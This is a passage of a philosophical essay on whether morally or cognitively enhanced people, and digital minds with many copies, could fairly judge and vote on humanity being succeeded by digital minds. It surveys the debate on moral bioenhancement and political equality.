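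But if a treatment left people unable to see anything worth keeping in ordinary human life, nothing said during the debate could lead them to reject succession. Whoever chose the treatment would already have settled the question.

A unanimous vote would look the same in both cases, but asking the deliberators about other possible successors could help distinguish the two. If they also endorsed minds that would live in constant pain, something would clearly have gone wrong. It would be just as important to vary what happened to the humans, who might live alongside their successors, gradually stop having children, or be killed by the successors. If the deliberators gave the same answer every time, they would no longer be giving any weight to what happened to humans, even if they talked sensibly about everything else.

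Passing such a test would show that the deliberators could still reject a proposal after enhancement, so their endorsement could still count for something. It wouldn't prove that their verdict on the real proposal was right. A moderate improvement in memory or logic should leave people able to pass. Radical changes to what they care about might not, even if the changes were meant to protect humanity. Making deliberators incapable of favouring any successor, for example, would also settle the question before they discussed it.

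## Can moral bioenhancement produce better judges without dictating their conclusions?

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change to improve moral motives, judgement or behaviour. A drug that left deliberators unable to favour any successor would dictate their verdict. Most supporters of moral bioenhancement want something milder, mainly to make people kinder and fairer. These traits seem good in a judge, but they might already incline the judge towards one side of the succession question.

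The best-known argument for moral bioenhancement is about survival and has nothing to do with succession.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published the argument in 2008. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five steps in order to attack them. In shortened form they are:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
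2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. Even if very few people want to do this, a huge population will contain some of them, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still, until someone finds effective moral enhancement and people use it.

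Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend the first step with an everyday example. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card. Their extreme case is Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because no single act can guarantee that life will continue.

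The next two steps depend on how many people have dangerous technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten million would use a weapon that could kill everybody. If 1,000 people can build such a weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about one in 10,000. If ten million people can build it, the chance is about 63%, even though no individual has become more willing to use it.

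In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) think human morality is badly suited to this situation because humans evolved in small groups with simple tools, and so care most about the near future and the people around them. Someone may feel strong sympathy for one person in pain, but she can't feel a hundred times as much for a hundred people. Moral education has not overcome these limits. Persson and Savulescu suggest that people have improved morally only a little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, while technology has changed enormously.

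They want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They believe both motives have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in their sense of justice. They describe their proposal as cautious and accept that people could misuse moral bioenhancement, that it wouldn't be enough without education and better institutions, and that nobody yet knows whether a safe and effective method exists.

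In Ord's plan, the long reflection begins only after humanity has escaped dangers of this kind, so the argument gives no direct reason to alter the people deliberating. But if people had made themselves more altruistic to survive, they would still be more altruistic when they decided whether humanity should have successors.

### Freedom and delay

Harris rejects the first step, the claim that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. He points out that vaccines save millions, and that in December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board, probably saved everyone in a few moments by tackling a man who was trying to set off a bomb. Persson and Savulescu answer that such chances are rare and depend on somebody else having created the danger. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a group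 that released the virus in every major airport could cause a global epidemic much more quickly.

They seem right about this, though their argument could hold without it. If even one kind of harm is permanent and more people are becoming able to cause it, that is reason to worry, however easy it is to save lives.

Harris also objects that moral bioenhancement would threaten freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks there would be no virtue in doing right if people couldn't choose to do wrong.

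Persson and Savulescu reply that the objection about lost freedom misunderstands how moral motives work. An honest woman who would never consider robbing her grandmother is no less free than a thief. If our choices can be free even though they have causes, an enhanced person is as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, then no drug could fully determine them either, so some freedom will remain.

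This is a fair answer to the claim that very good people are unfree, but it doesn't address who chose their motives. A naturally generous woman and a woman whose government made her generous might behave exactly the same way, but we could still object to what the government did.

Another of Harris's worries matters more for a panel of judges. He doubts that any treatment could remove bad strong aversions, such as racial hatred, and leave those that are part of being moral, though he says he would welcome one that did. We would think something was wrong with a man who felt no anger, for example, towards someone who had tortured his friends. A treatment that made deliberators less hostile to strangers might also leave them able to discuss killing everyone without horror.

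If humanity held back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, people would go on dying from diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Harris adds that catastrophes can come from incompetence as well as malice, and that greater intelligence might reduce incompetence. Persson and Savulescu, who want both kinds of enhancement at once, deny that they proposed delaying cognitive enhancement. But in 2008 they wrote that it would have to come with a moral enhancement that "extends to all of us", and nobody knows how to provide that.

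Holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement arrives might even defeat its own purpose, by delaying moral enhancement too and prolonging the original danger. Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that moral enhancement needs major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement could speed up. They present this objection as new, but Fenton had already made it in *The perils of failing to enhance*, her reply to the 2008 paper.

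Gordon and Ragonese suggest introducing enhancement in two stages. First, scientists working on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement, after psychological screening to exclude anyone who might want to destroy the world. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, it would be available to everyone and voluntary, except that people who also wanted cognitive enhancement would have to undergo moral enhancement first.

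This plan might well make the world safer, but it would be an awkward way to choose judges. Apart from a few scientists, everyone with an enhanced mind would also have had a moral treatment, perhaps the same one. If that treatment made people favour digital minds, the cleverest people would tend to agree about succession because of it, and their agreement would look very impressive. People who refused the treatment would be the least able to argue with them, because most would not have enhanced minds.

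The plan also assumes that the two kinds of enhancement are separate. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that we can't cleanly separate them as aims, because flourishing as a thinker partly depends on certain moral goods. For example, someone too proud to listen to objections will reason badly about the future, however good her memory is.

### Schaefer's distinction

*Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer, 2015) distinguishes two ways of trying to make people morally better. A direct intervention aims to give people particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that its designer considers right. An indirect intervention aims to make people more reliable at working out what is right and doing it, without specifying what that is. A pill designed to make people oppose eating meat would be direct. A pill that helped them notice contradictions in their own views would be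 indirect, and might lead them to give up meat or to stop feeling guilty about eating it.

Schaefer objects to large programmes of direct enhancement because they reduce disagreement, and dissenters are often the people who notice where the designer may be wrong. In an example he borrows from John Stuart Mill, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius was wise and conscientious but persecuted Christians because he thought society needed a shared doctrine. If a drug had given every Roman the emperor's convictions, nobody would have told him he was wrong.

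Choosing only traits that everyone admires doesn't avoid the problem. Nearly everybody favours justice, but some people think it means equality and others think it means getting what you deserve. A drug would have to strengthen one conception or another. Its designers would also have to decide how much altruism is enough, which people disagree about too. Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, complains that Persson and Savulescu build their own answer into their definition of moral enhancement as the strengthening of altruism and justice.

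Schaefer recommends pursuing indirect enhancement by improving people's logic, their grasp of concepts and their resistance to biases, such as noticing only the evidence that supports what they already think. He also wants to reduce weakness of will, so that people more often do what they have decided is right. He would even let someone change her own motives directly, for example by taking a drug to become more generous, provided that nobody pressed her to. The drug would not necessarily have failed if she later disagreed with the people who made it.

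Schaefer anticipates that someone who wants people to become altruists might find that a certain style of reasoning tends to produce altruists, and then spread it in the name of better reasoning. He counts this as direct enhancement, because the designer chose the method for the conclusions it tends to produce.

His distinction depends largely on what the designer intends, which limits its use for decisions about succession. The islanders' memory pill was indirect on his definition because its makers only wanted better memories, but it also brought a fondness for novelty that tipped the vote. Whether any enhancement can avoid such unintended changes in values is a separate question. A designer with no view about succession is less likely to bias the result deliberately, but he can still do so by accident.

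### Is any virtue neutral about succession?

Persson and Savulescu say that moral reasoning has to settle how far altruism should extend, and they are sympathetic to extending it to every being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. That would include digital minds if they are conscious, and there could be vastly more of them than humans. So a drug that widened people's empathy might make them more willing to hand over the future to digital minds, while one that strengthened loyalty to their own group might make them less willing.

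It is hard to predict even this much, because nearly every admired trait could push either way.

| Trait the drug strengthens | How it could favour successors | How it could favour humans |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Digital minds seem to matter as much as people do | It goes mostly to beings with human faces |
| Loyalty | Uploads feel loyal to other uploads | People feel loyal to other people |
| Reluctance to cause harm | Successors might suffer less than humans do | Replacing people who want to go on would harm them |
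| Sense of justice | New kinds of mind deserve an equal share | People already here have a right to stay |
| Impartiality | The happier or more numerous group counts for more | Clever posthumans can't favour their own kind |

Some philosophers hope for a definition of moral enhancement that nearly everyone could accept, and *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes a minimal one. A treatment qualifies if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation and doesn't make her less likely to consider anyone's welfare in any other. This sounds harmless, since the treatment doesn't reduce her concern for anyone.

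But suppose a deliberator gives the interests of humanity a weight of 10 and those of its proposed digital successors a weight of 6. When she can't satisfy both, she sides with humanity. After treatment she still gives humanity 10 but gives the successors 12, so she now votes to replace humans. The treatment meets the definition if digital minds are persons, but whether they are is one of the questions she was supposed to decide.

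Making the deliberators more impartial could prejudge one of the questions they have to decide. A judge in a dispute between two companies should favour neither, because neither has any claim to special favour. But people disagree about whether humans may favour their own kind when they choose who will inherit the future. Panickssery thinks they may, just as she may favour her own family. A drug that removed this preference from the deliberators would decide the question against her before they heard her argument. Both sides should be happy for the deliberators to take a drug that only stopped them from favouring their friends or taking bribes.

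Leaving people unenhanced isn't neutral either. Persson and Savulescu may be right that evolution left humans suspicious of outsiders, and digital minds would be very unfamiliar outsiders. Unenhanced deliberators might reject good successors merely because they seemed strange.

Schaefer's own list is easier to defend, but parts of it could be a problem here too. Supporters and opponents of succession can agree that rewording the question shouldn't change a deliberator's answer, but they won't agree on whether attachment to humanity is a bias. A treatment for bias might therefore remove something that one side considers a reason.

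Stronger willpower has a similar problem. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes it is his duty to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When the moment comes, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. Schaefer answers that such cases are unusual, and that people's considered judgements are generally better than their impulses. That may be true of giving to charity, where people have a lot of experience, but it is less clear for a question that nobody has had to answer. If a deliberator finds an argument for ending humanity convincing but can't bring herself to vote for it, her reluctance may be a sign that the argument is flawed.

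No trait is completely neutral, but some are much closer to neutral than others. One rough test is whether people on both sides of the successor question would agree to an enhancement before they knew how it would affect the vote. Most would probably agree to a better memory, or a better ability to state an opponent's case. A large increase in empathy would fail the test, because some people would refuse it for fear that it would bias the judges towards digital minds.

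### What drugs and brain stimulation have done so far

Present treatments are far from achieving any of this. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports one of the better-known experiments, in which 175 healthy volunteers weighed money against painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Each volunteer had taken citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin activity; levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; or a placebo.

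A single dose of citalopram nearly doubled the amount people would pay to avoid harming others. People were normally more reluctant to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, but levodopa eliminated this difference.

Citalopram, which increases serotonin activity, made people more averse to harming themselves as well as others, according to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*. So the drug may have made pain in general seem worse, without making people care more about others. The experiment tested a single dose in healthy people, and the effects may well differ in psychiatric patients.

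Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, at first seemed more promising. Researchers can give it as a nasal spray, and early experiments suggested that it made people more trusting and generous. But Persson and Savulescu themselves report that, in dilemmas about killing one person to save several, people who had taken oxytocin were significantly more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. The hormone may strengthen people's sympathy for their own group without extending it to outsiders.

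Even oxytocin's basic effect on trust is in doubt. Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough combined the trust experiments in 2015 and found no reliable effect. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a much larger replication, with 677 participants. Oxytocin did not make people more trusting under conditions like those of the original experiment. The finding about race may be no more reliable, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict how someone on oxytocin would treat digital minds.

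Brain stimulation has also produced mixed results. Christian Ruff and colleagues found in 2013 that stimulating part of the right prefrontal cortex made people share money more fairly when the other player could punish them, but less fairly when nobody could. Whether the stimulation counts as an improvement therefore depends on the situation. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulation can alter particular capacities that contribute to moral behaviour, but not morality as a whole, and not always in the desired direction. Greater empathy, for example, might make people kinder to their own group and more vengeful towards outsiders.

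Researchers disagree about whether psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin amplify the values people already have or push everyone towards liberal and anti-authoritarian views, a question Langlitz, Dyck and colleagues raise in *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* (2021). Some studies suggest the drugs do push people towards those views, but one of the most cited followed only seven patients, who had taken psilocybin for depression and knew they were taking it.

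If psychedelics amplify deliberators' own values, supporters and opponents of succession might both become more certain and less willing to compromise. If the drugs push everyone in one direction, they could change the result. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* notes that some societies have used psychedelics for millennia, usually along with spiritual practices, to encourage qualities that most people would call moral. Those practices may account for much of the effect.

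*Moral Judgment*, a review about multiple sclerosis, reports that hormones and drugs can change moral judgements, with some studies finding a shift towards utilitarian answers and others a shift away from them. A typical question is whether to kill one person to save five, and the utilitarian answer is yes. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that answer is right, so a drug that made people give either answer more often would not obviously improve them.

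*Grounded in Biology* points out that critics also dispute how much we can learn about real life from such dilemmas. Judging humanity's future is even less like these dilemmas than everyday choices are. The volunteers made quick choices about shocks, money or imaginary strangers during the few hours a drug was in their bodies. Deliberators would have to understand difficult arguments over many years, change their minds for good reasons, and care about beings that don't yet exist. No experiment with these drugs has measured any of this.

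### Compulsory and secret enhancement

Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever existed, it should be compulsory. In 2017 they wrote more cautiously that governments might be justified in imposing it without people's informed consent, especially on children. They point out that parents already shape their children's characters without asking, and that every society uses laws to make people behave. Another argument for compulsion is that if one malicious person can destroy the world, a voluntary programme that misses malicious people achieves very little.

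Gordon and Ragonese reject compulsion because it violates people's right to control their own bodies. The comparison with law is also weaker than it looks. A man who pays a tax because he fears prison can still think the tax is wicked and campaign against it, but he would do neither if the government gave him a drug that made him approve of it.

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that *if* moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, governments should administer it secretly. He sees compulsory enhancement as a public health measure, like adding fluoride to water, and thinks a secret programme would respect liberty, equality and autonomy better than an open one. People could carry on with their lives, because the government wouldn't have to track down and force those who refused.

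Many readers will take this as a reason to reject compulsion altogether. Secrecy might improve safety, but it would ruin a deliberation. Schaefer notes that someone who knows a treatment has affected her intuitions can try to compensate by trusting them less, which someone who doesn't know can't do. If a government put the drug in the whole world's water, there would be no untreated people left for comparison, and only the officials who knew about it could explain why humanity had changed its mind.

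Governments and rich organisations would also choose the virtues, and Schaefer expects them to promote whatever serves their own interests. They could do this without being openly wicked, since patience, gratitude and respect for authority are real virtues in moderation and also make people easier to govern. A company that made digital minds might sincerely believe that people should have more empathy for those minds.

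Morally imperfect people would have to run the programme meant to cure moral imperfection, which Persson and Savulescu call the bootstrapping problem. They reply that doing nothing is also dangerous, and that the programme should become safer as the people running it become better. The second claim would be true if the first treatment was good. If it was slightly wrong, the people it changed would choose the next treatment by slightly wrong standards and might see nothing to correct.

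The reply about danger is much weaker once humanity is safe. A government facing engineered plagues could at least claim that it had no time to persuade everybody, but no government could claim that during a reflection lasting centuries.

### Better judgement or just a different one?

Schaefer sees a problem with testing moral enhancement by its results. If researchers count a treatment as successful when people reach the conclusions the researchers like, they have turned it into direct enhancement. He would therefore test how people reason, for instance by checking whether they make fewer logical mistakes.

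Suppose researchers show volunteers 200 videos of people who seem to be in pain. The pain is real in 100 of them, and an actor is pretending in the other 100. The volunteers have to say which is which.

| | Real pain recognised | Actors mistaken for people in pain | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Drug A | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| Drug B | 80 | 20 | 160 |

Drug A has only made people more inclined to say yes. They recognise 20 more cases of real pain but are also fooled by 20 more actors. Drug B has made people better at telling real pain from acting. This difference isn't visible in the first column alone, where both drugs appear to have made people more sensitive to suffering.

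This distinction matters for succession because deliberators on drug A might see suffering in any machine that complained convincingly, and vote to protect it at humanity's expense. Nobody has one set of digital minds known to be conscious and another known not to be, so researchers would have to test the drug on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carried over to judging digital minds.

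Researchers could test reasoning about succession without deciding which side is right. They could write 40 arguments, half for succession and half against, and put a logical error in half of each set. A treatment that improves judgement should help people find the errors on both sides. If it helped them find errors only in the arguments against succession, it would be turning them into advocates for succession. Researchers could also present the same proposal in different words or a different order, and check whether the treatment made deliberators' answers more consistent.

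Researchers should give the drug to people who already disagree about succession, and a placebo to others like them. If supporters and opponents both moved towards succession, the drug might be pushing them, or it might have helped the opponents notice a shared mistake. To find out, researchers should ask those who changed their minds for their reasons and show these to people who had taken the placebo. If the reasons persuaded nobody in the placebo group, we should suspect that the drug was pushing people towards succession.

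The last check is to let the drug wear off. Someone who follows a proof after a strong coffee still accepts it the next morning. If a deliberator supported succession only while she was taking an empathy drug, and couldn't say afterwards what she had understood, the drug probably changed her feelings more than her understanding. She might have lost a real insight when it wore off, but she could still compare the two states and describe both to others. Someone with an edited gene could never make that comparison, so a permanent change would need much better evidence before anyone relied on it.

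## Would unenhanced people keep equal political standing?

Tests like these could show that a treatment had made some people better judges than everyone else. Democracies give nearly every adult the same vote and the same basic freedoms, however well they reason. But democracies developed among people whose abilities differ only moderately, and some philosophers doubt that this equality would or should survive if some people became far cleverer than the rest.

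### Wikler's argument

The philosopher Daniel Wikler made the case against equality in a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement*. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes its main steps, which are roughly these:

1. Society may restrict the freedom of adults who can't manage their own affairs, to protect them from serious harm.
2. Whether someone can manage depends on the tasks her society sets.
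3. The majority may arrange society to suit itself, even if this puts some tasks beyond less able people.
4. An enhanced majority could arrange society in a way that unenhanced people couldn't manage.
5. So an enhanced majority could be justified in restricting unenhanced people's freedom.

In Wikler's example, people with mild intellectual disabilities get on well on certain farms but struggle when they move to a city, though their minds haven't changed. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that completing an American tax return takes an IQ of around 90, which more than a fifth of adults don't have. If enhanced people redesigned the form so that it took an IQ of 130, about 98% of unenhanced people would fail.

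Wikler suspects that people with ordinary minds may object to his conclusion only because they would be the ones losing their freedom. Hanson similarly asks anyone who thinks a superior mind entitles her to run other people's lives whether she would let people with greatly enhanced minds run hers.

The tax return example also shows a weakness in the argument. People who can't complete the form usually get help with it, and they still choose where to live and whom to marry. If someone can't do a task that society sets, helping them should be considered well before taking away their rights.

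The third premise also favors the majority too much. Suppose a city put stairs at every entrance and then made wheelchair users stay at home for their own safety. Those residents could fairly reply that the city should have built ramps. Wikler could answer that some complexity is worth having, or even necessary. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies need increasing cognitive capacity to deal with problems such as climate change. But a majority that builds a demanding society should make it as manageable as it reasonably can before restricting anyone. Enhanced people would have less excuse than we do for not doing so, since they would be better at designing simple forms.

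### Gentzel's reply

Michael Gentzel answers Wikler in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023). He argues that classical liberalism, which gives individuals wide freedom to run their own lives, does not allow enhanced people to restrict people with normal minds for their own good, even though it allows competent adults to restrict incompetent ones in this way.

An obvious objection is that Gentzel draws the line where it suits people like us, and that the man who moved from the farm to the city might want to draw it elsewhere.

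The best defence of equal standing is that people's competence to run their own lives doesn't depend on how they compare with others. When doctors assess whether a patient can refuse an operation, they ask whether she understands what it involves, can weigh the risks and can communicate a choice. Similarly, a woman who could make her own decisions about marriage, work and religion can still make them after other people become far more intelligent.

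An unenhanced person might not be able to understand some new choices, such as a contract that lets a company run altered copies of her mind. It could be reasonable to stop her from signing it, but that wouldn't justify restricting what she says or where she lives. Gentzel's reply therefore works for most existing freedoms, while Wikler may be right about a few new ones.

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal state that offers everyone safe and beneficial genetic enhancements, which many refuse because they distrust the government and scientists. Bognar considers their refusal irrational, but he still thinks that treating them as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead to coercion. During a long reflection, some people would have better reasons to refuse. They might think, for example, that nobody should radically change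 human minds until humanity has decided whether it wants successors.

Voting is harder to defend in this way, because a vote affects other people. Enhanced people could argue that barring the unenhanced from voting on succession would protect digital minds or future generations from a badly reasoned decision, rather than protect the unenhanced from themselves. John Stuart Mill, perhaps the most famous classical liberal, wanted educated people to have extra votes. So someone can consistently defend ordinary people's personal freedom while rejecting equal votes.

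### Equality above a threshold

A stronger argument for equal votes is that political equality depends on passing a threshold, above which differences in ability don't matter. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared people to points in a circle, which are all equally inside it whether they are near the centre or the edge. He thought people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life, and that those with more of these capacities aren't owed more.

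This explains how people with unequal abilities can be equals. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post asking how democracy could work among uploads, argues that equal rights make sense for humans because their abilities, needs and desires are so similar, and that uploads could vary far more. On Rawls's account, any two people inside the circle are equals however far apart they are, so their equality doesn't depend on similarity.

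But the circle doesn't explain why we should ignore the differences inside it. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Ian Carter suggested that the reason is respect. Once someone passes the minimum, we should treat her as "opaque", meaning that we don't look inside her to grade the capacities that make her a person. An examiner can still test whether she drives well enough to have a licence, but the state should not assess how good she is at being a moral agent and adjust her basic rights accordingly.

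Enhanced people might accept all this and ask for a second, higher threshold. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, explains how there could be one. No improvement beyond a strong threshold makes any difference, but beyond a weak threshold a much larger improvement might, even though moderate ones don't. For example, a Spanish school may put everyone with moderately good Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class.

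Agar discusses moral status, but the distinction also applies to political equality. Present humans would be equal on either view, because they might all belong in the intermediate class. So a professor and a slow learner being equals today doesn't show whether both would be equal to a posthuman.

A large gap in ability, however, doesn't by itself justify a second threshold. Unlike a sheep, a person can make a promise and take responsibility for breaking it, which is a reason to treat the two differently. Someone who can remember ten thousand promises isn't responsible for them in any new sense. Likewise, an unenhanced person can still understand that a vote will affect her grandchildren and form a view about it, even if a posthuman can form a better one.

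Higher thresholds are reasonable for particular jobs. For example, only people who can follow a very difficult proof should check it. Standards for voting are more dangerous because the people who set them can use them to keep power. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and could decide whether an answer was good enough. Enhanced officials would have a similar opportunity, and unenhanced people might find it much harder to show that a test was unfair.

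### Could posthumans count for more?

A higher threshold might also give posthumans a higher moral status, meaning they would matter more in their own right. Moral status affects what others may do to someone and what they owe her.

Agar describes the argument of the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who doubts that enhancement could have this effect. Buchanan thinks that all persons have the same moral status, and that a being is a person once it can reason about what to do and hold itself and others accountable. If it gets better at these things, it becomes an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. Buchanan admits that we may lack the imagination to describe a higher status, but he doesn't find the idea convincing until somebody describes one.

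Agar thinks post-persons, beings with a higher status than persons, are possible. Persons already seem inviolable, which leaves little room for a higher status, but Agar answers with Jeff McMahan's argument that inviolability comes in degrees. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few nuclear power workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If it could be right to kill one ordinary person to save a million, it might take ten million ordinary lives to justify killing one post-person.

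Agar also explains why we can't describe the higher status. If it depends on a form of reasoning we don't have, we can't fully understand it, since anyone who understood that reasoning could do it. He therefore thinks we should defer to sincere beings who are cleverer than we are. He expects they would probably recognise a higher status, because we know of three levels (rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons) and there is unlimited room for reasoning better than ours.

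Three examples are very little evidence, as Agar partly acknowledges. The steps between them also involve more than an increase in intelligence, since sheep differ from rocks in that they can suffer, and people differ from sheep in that they can be accountable. Agar has not identified a comparable capacity that post-persons would have. If we asked posthumans whether they deserved a higher status, they would be judging their own case.

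Douglas's *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) argues that Buchanan's reply fails, but offers a different answer to people who oppose enhancement on these grounds. Brennan mentions a 2020 paper by J. Gray that argues in the opposite direction, claiming that radical enhancement could *lower* someone's moral status.

Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because they might be justified in using humans for medical experiments. The humans might get little in return, just as monkeys in today's experiments don't get expensive new treatments before human patients do. Agar also considers a future in which enhanced minds use all available matter for thinking, including human bodies. If he is right, creating post-persons before deciding about succession could change which decision is morally correct.

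But a higher moral status wouldn't automatically bring extra votes, so giving post-persons more political power would need a separate argument. Most people think a baby's life matters as much as an adult's, though babies can't vote. Similarly, killing a post-person might be harder to justify than killing an ordinary person, even if post-persons had no right to decide what happens to everyone else.

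### How many votes should a million copies have?

A threshold protects unenhanced people from losing their votes to cleverer people, but they could still be outnumbered. *Ideas wanted* asks what "one person, one vote" would mean if people could copy themselves repeatedly.

Suppose 300 of the thousand islanders want to leave the island to digital people and 700 don't. One of the 300 is an upload, and she makes 401 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote and agrees with her, her side wins by 701 to 700. Running the copies for the hour it took them to vote would cost about $8 million, at $20,000 an hour for each copy, the lowest running cost in the 2026 memo on brain emulation.

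If she made a million copies of herself, the 700 opponents could decide an issue only when the copies were almost evenly divided. But each copy might be conscious and able to reason, and on Rawls's view it would then have as good a claim to equality as the original. No simple voting rule handles this conflict well.

| Rule | Votes for the upload and her million copies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
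| Every mind has a vote | 1,000,001 | Whoever can afford the most copies wins |
| Copies share the original's vote | 1 | A copy who has lived her own life for a century still has about a millionth of a vote |
| Copies vote after 18 years | 1 at first, 1,000,001 later | Someone patient can still take over |
| Only the original votes | 1 | A million people have no vote |
| The law limits copying | Depends on the limit | The government has to control how minds reproduce |

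A rule that copies must become different enough before they can vote would be easy to cheat, since an upload's operators could alter the copies only as much as the rule required. Even the 18-year wait, which seems fair because children also wait, would make little difference in a reflection lasting centuries.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) covers resources as well as influence. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that digital minds might be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being and could become far more numerous. Even if only humans could vote, someone who wanted to maximise total well-being might think digital minds should get nearly all the resources.

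Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring such minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity. They recommend reforming moral norms and institutions, and planning which kinds of digital minds to create. Most of the rules in the table are reforms, while a limit on copying is part of planning which minds to create. Such planning has an important advantage before a vote on succession, because denying votes to a million existing copies may wrong them, whereas never making the copies takes a vote away from nobody.

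*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that current human norms won't always be appropriate for digital minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the proposals are still too human, as if adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the Declaration's basic concepts no longer apply. This objection has some force. If two copies merged their memories every night, for example, it would be unclear whether they were one voter or two, and votes couldn't be divided fairly until someone had settled that question.

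### Would cleverer citizens make democracy better?

Jefferson and colleagues argue that enhancement could strengthen democracy by increasing civic virtue, the qualities people need to be good citizens. These include intellectual qualities, such as understanding what the candidates propose, and motivational ones, such as tolerating opponents and bothering to vote.

Enhancements that helped people learn could make ordinary education more effective, so more citizens could assess difficult policies. Jefferson and colleagues also cite research finding that better-informed citizens tend to be more tolerant and more active in their communities. This link might exist only because politically active families raise well-informed children, but some studies suggest that education itself improves citizenship.

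This evidence is indirect, because the studies are about schooling and knowledge, not drugs or implants. Stimulants such as methylphenidate have been in use for decades without any obvious improvement in politics. Jefferson and colleagues reply that few people have taken them for civic purposes or alongside civic education. They also think drugs might one day increase trust and cooperation directly, though they admit reliable methods are a long way off.

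If everyone had such enhancements, the case would be fairly strong. Jefferson and colleagues also consider what would happen if only an elite had them and used its political skill to manipulate everyone else. They reply that governments could spread the enhancements more evenly, and that cleverer citizens may also be more cooperative. They also point out that different groups often want the same things; for example, if enhanced people campaign for a more stable economy, unenhanced people benefit too.

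That is a reasonable answer for economic policy, but it doesn't carry over well to succession. Enhanced people might expect to flourish alongside digital successors, while unenhanced people might expect to disappear. Both groups would want the decision-makers to understand the arguments, but they could want opposite results. Offering the enhancements to everyone wouldn't solve this if some people refused them on principle.

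Jefferson and colleagues also have doubts about enhancing only political leaders. They cite evidence that voters may be put off by a candidate more than about 20 IQ points cleverer than they are. Voters would also have to watch the leaders for signs of corruption, which takes some intelligence. The same reasoning applies to a small group of enhanced deliberators, since a wider gap in intelligence would make it both more important and harder for everyone else to check what they were doing.

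### Having a vote and having an influence

Unenhanced people could keep every legal right and still have very little influence over whether humanity should have successors. In Bognar's imagined society, they keep their votes and freedoms but gradually lose the best jobs and positions to enhanced people. Some philosophers would expect these advantages to turn into entrenched political power, which the enhanced could use to dominate the rest.

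Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how ordinary people could lose their part in politics without anyone repealing a law. We think it is permissible to have political institutions that children and some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand. Superenhanced people might similarly be entitled to set up institutions too complex for us.

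The comparison with children is imperfect, because most children will eventually take part and every adult was once a child. Unenhanced adults would lose a role they already had, and they would not regain it by growing older. Douglas counts this exclusion as a harm, though he also points out that enhancement might benefit the unenhanced through lower prices and faster scientific progress. Lower prices would be poor compensation for losing a say in whether unenhanced people should continue to exist.

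The people who word a proposal can also have much more influence over the outcome than other voters, even if everyone has an equal vote. Unenhanced voters might reject a proposal to hand the future to digital minds, but accept one that gave digital minds the same right to have children as humans. If digital minds could then copy themselves without limit, the second proposal could produce much the same result as the first.

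Persuasion could matter as much as wording. Suppose all 100 enhanced people on the island support succession, while the 900 unenhanced people split 270 for and 630 against. Succession loses by 630 to 370. If the enhanced people persuade 131 of the opponents, about one in five, it wins by 501 to 499. This needn't be unfair, since the 131 may have heard a good argument and understood it. But if they changed their votes only because they trusted cleverer people whose reasons they couldn't follow, it is much less clear that they were using any judgement of their own.

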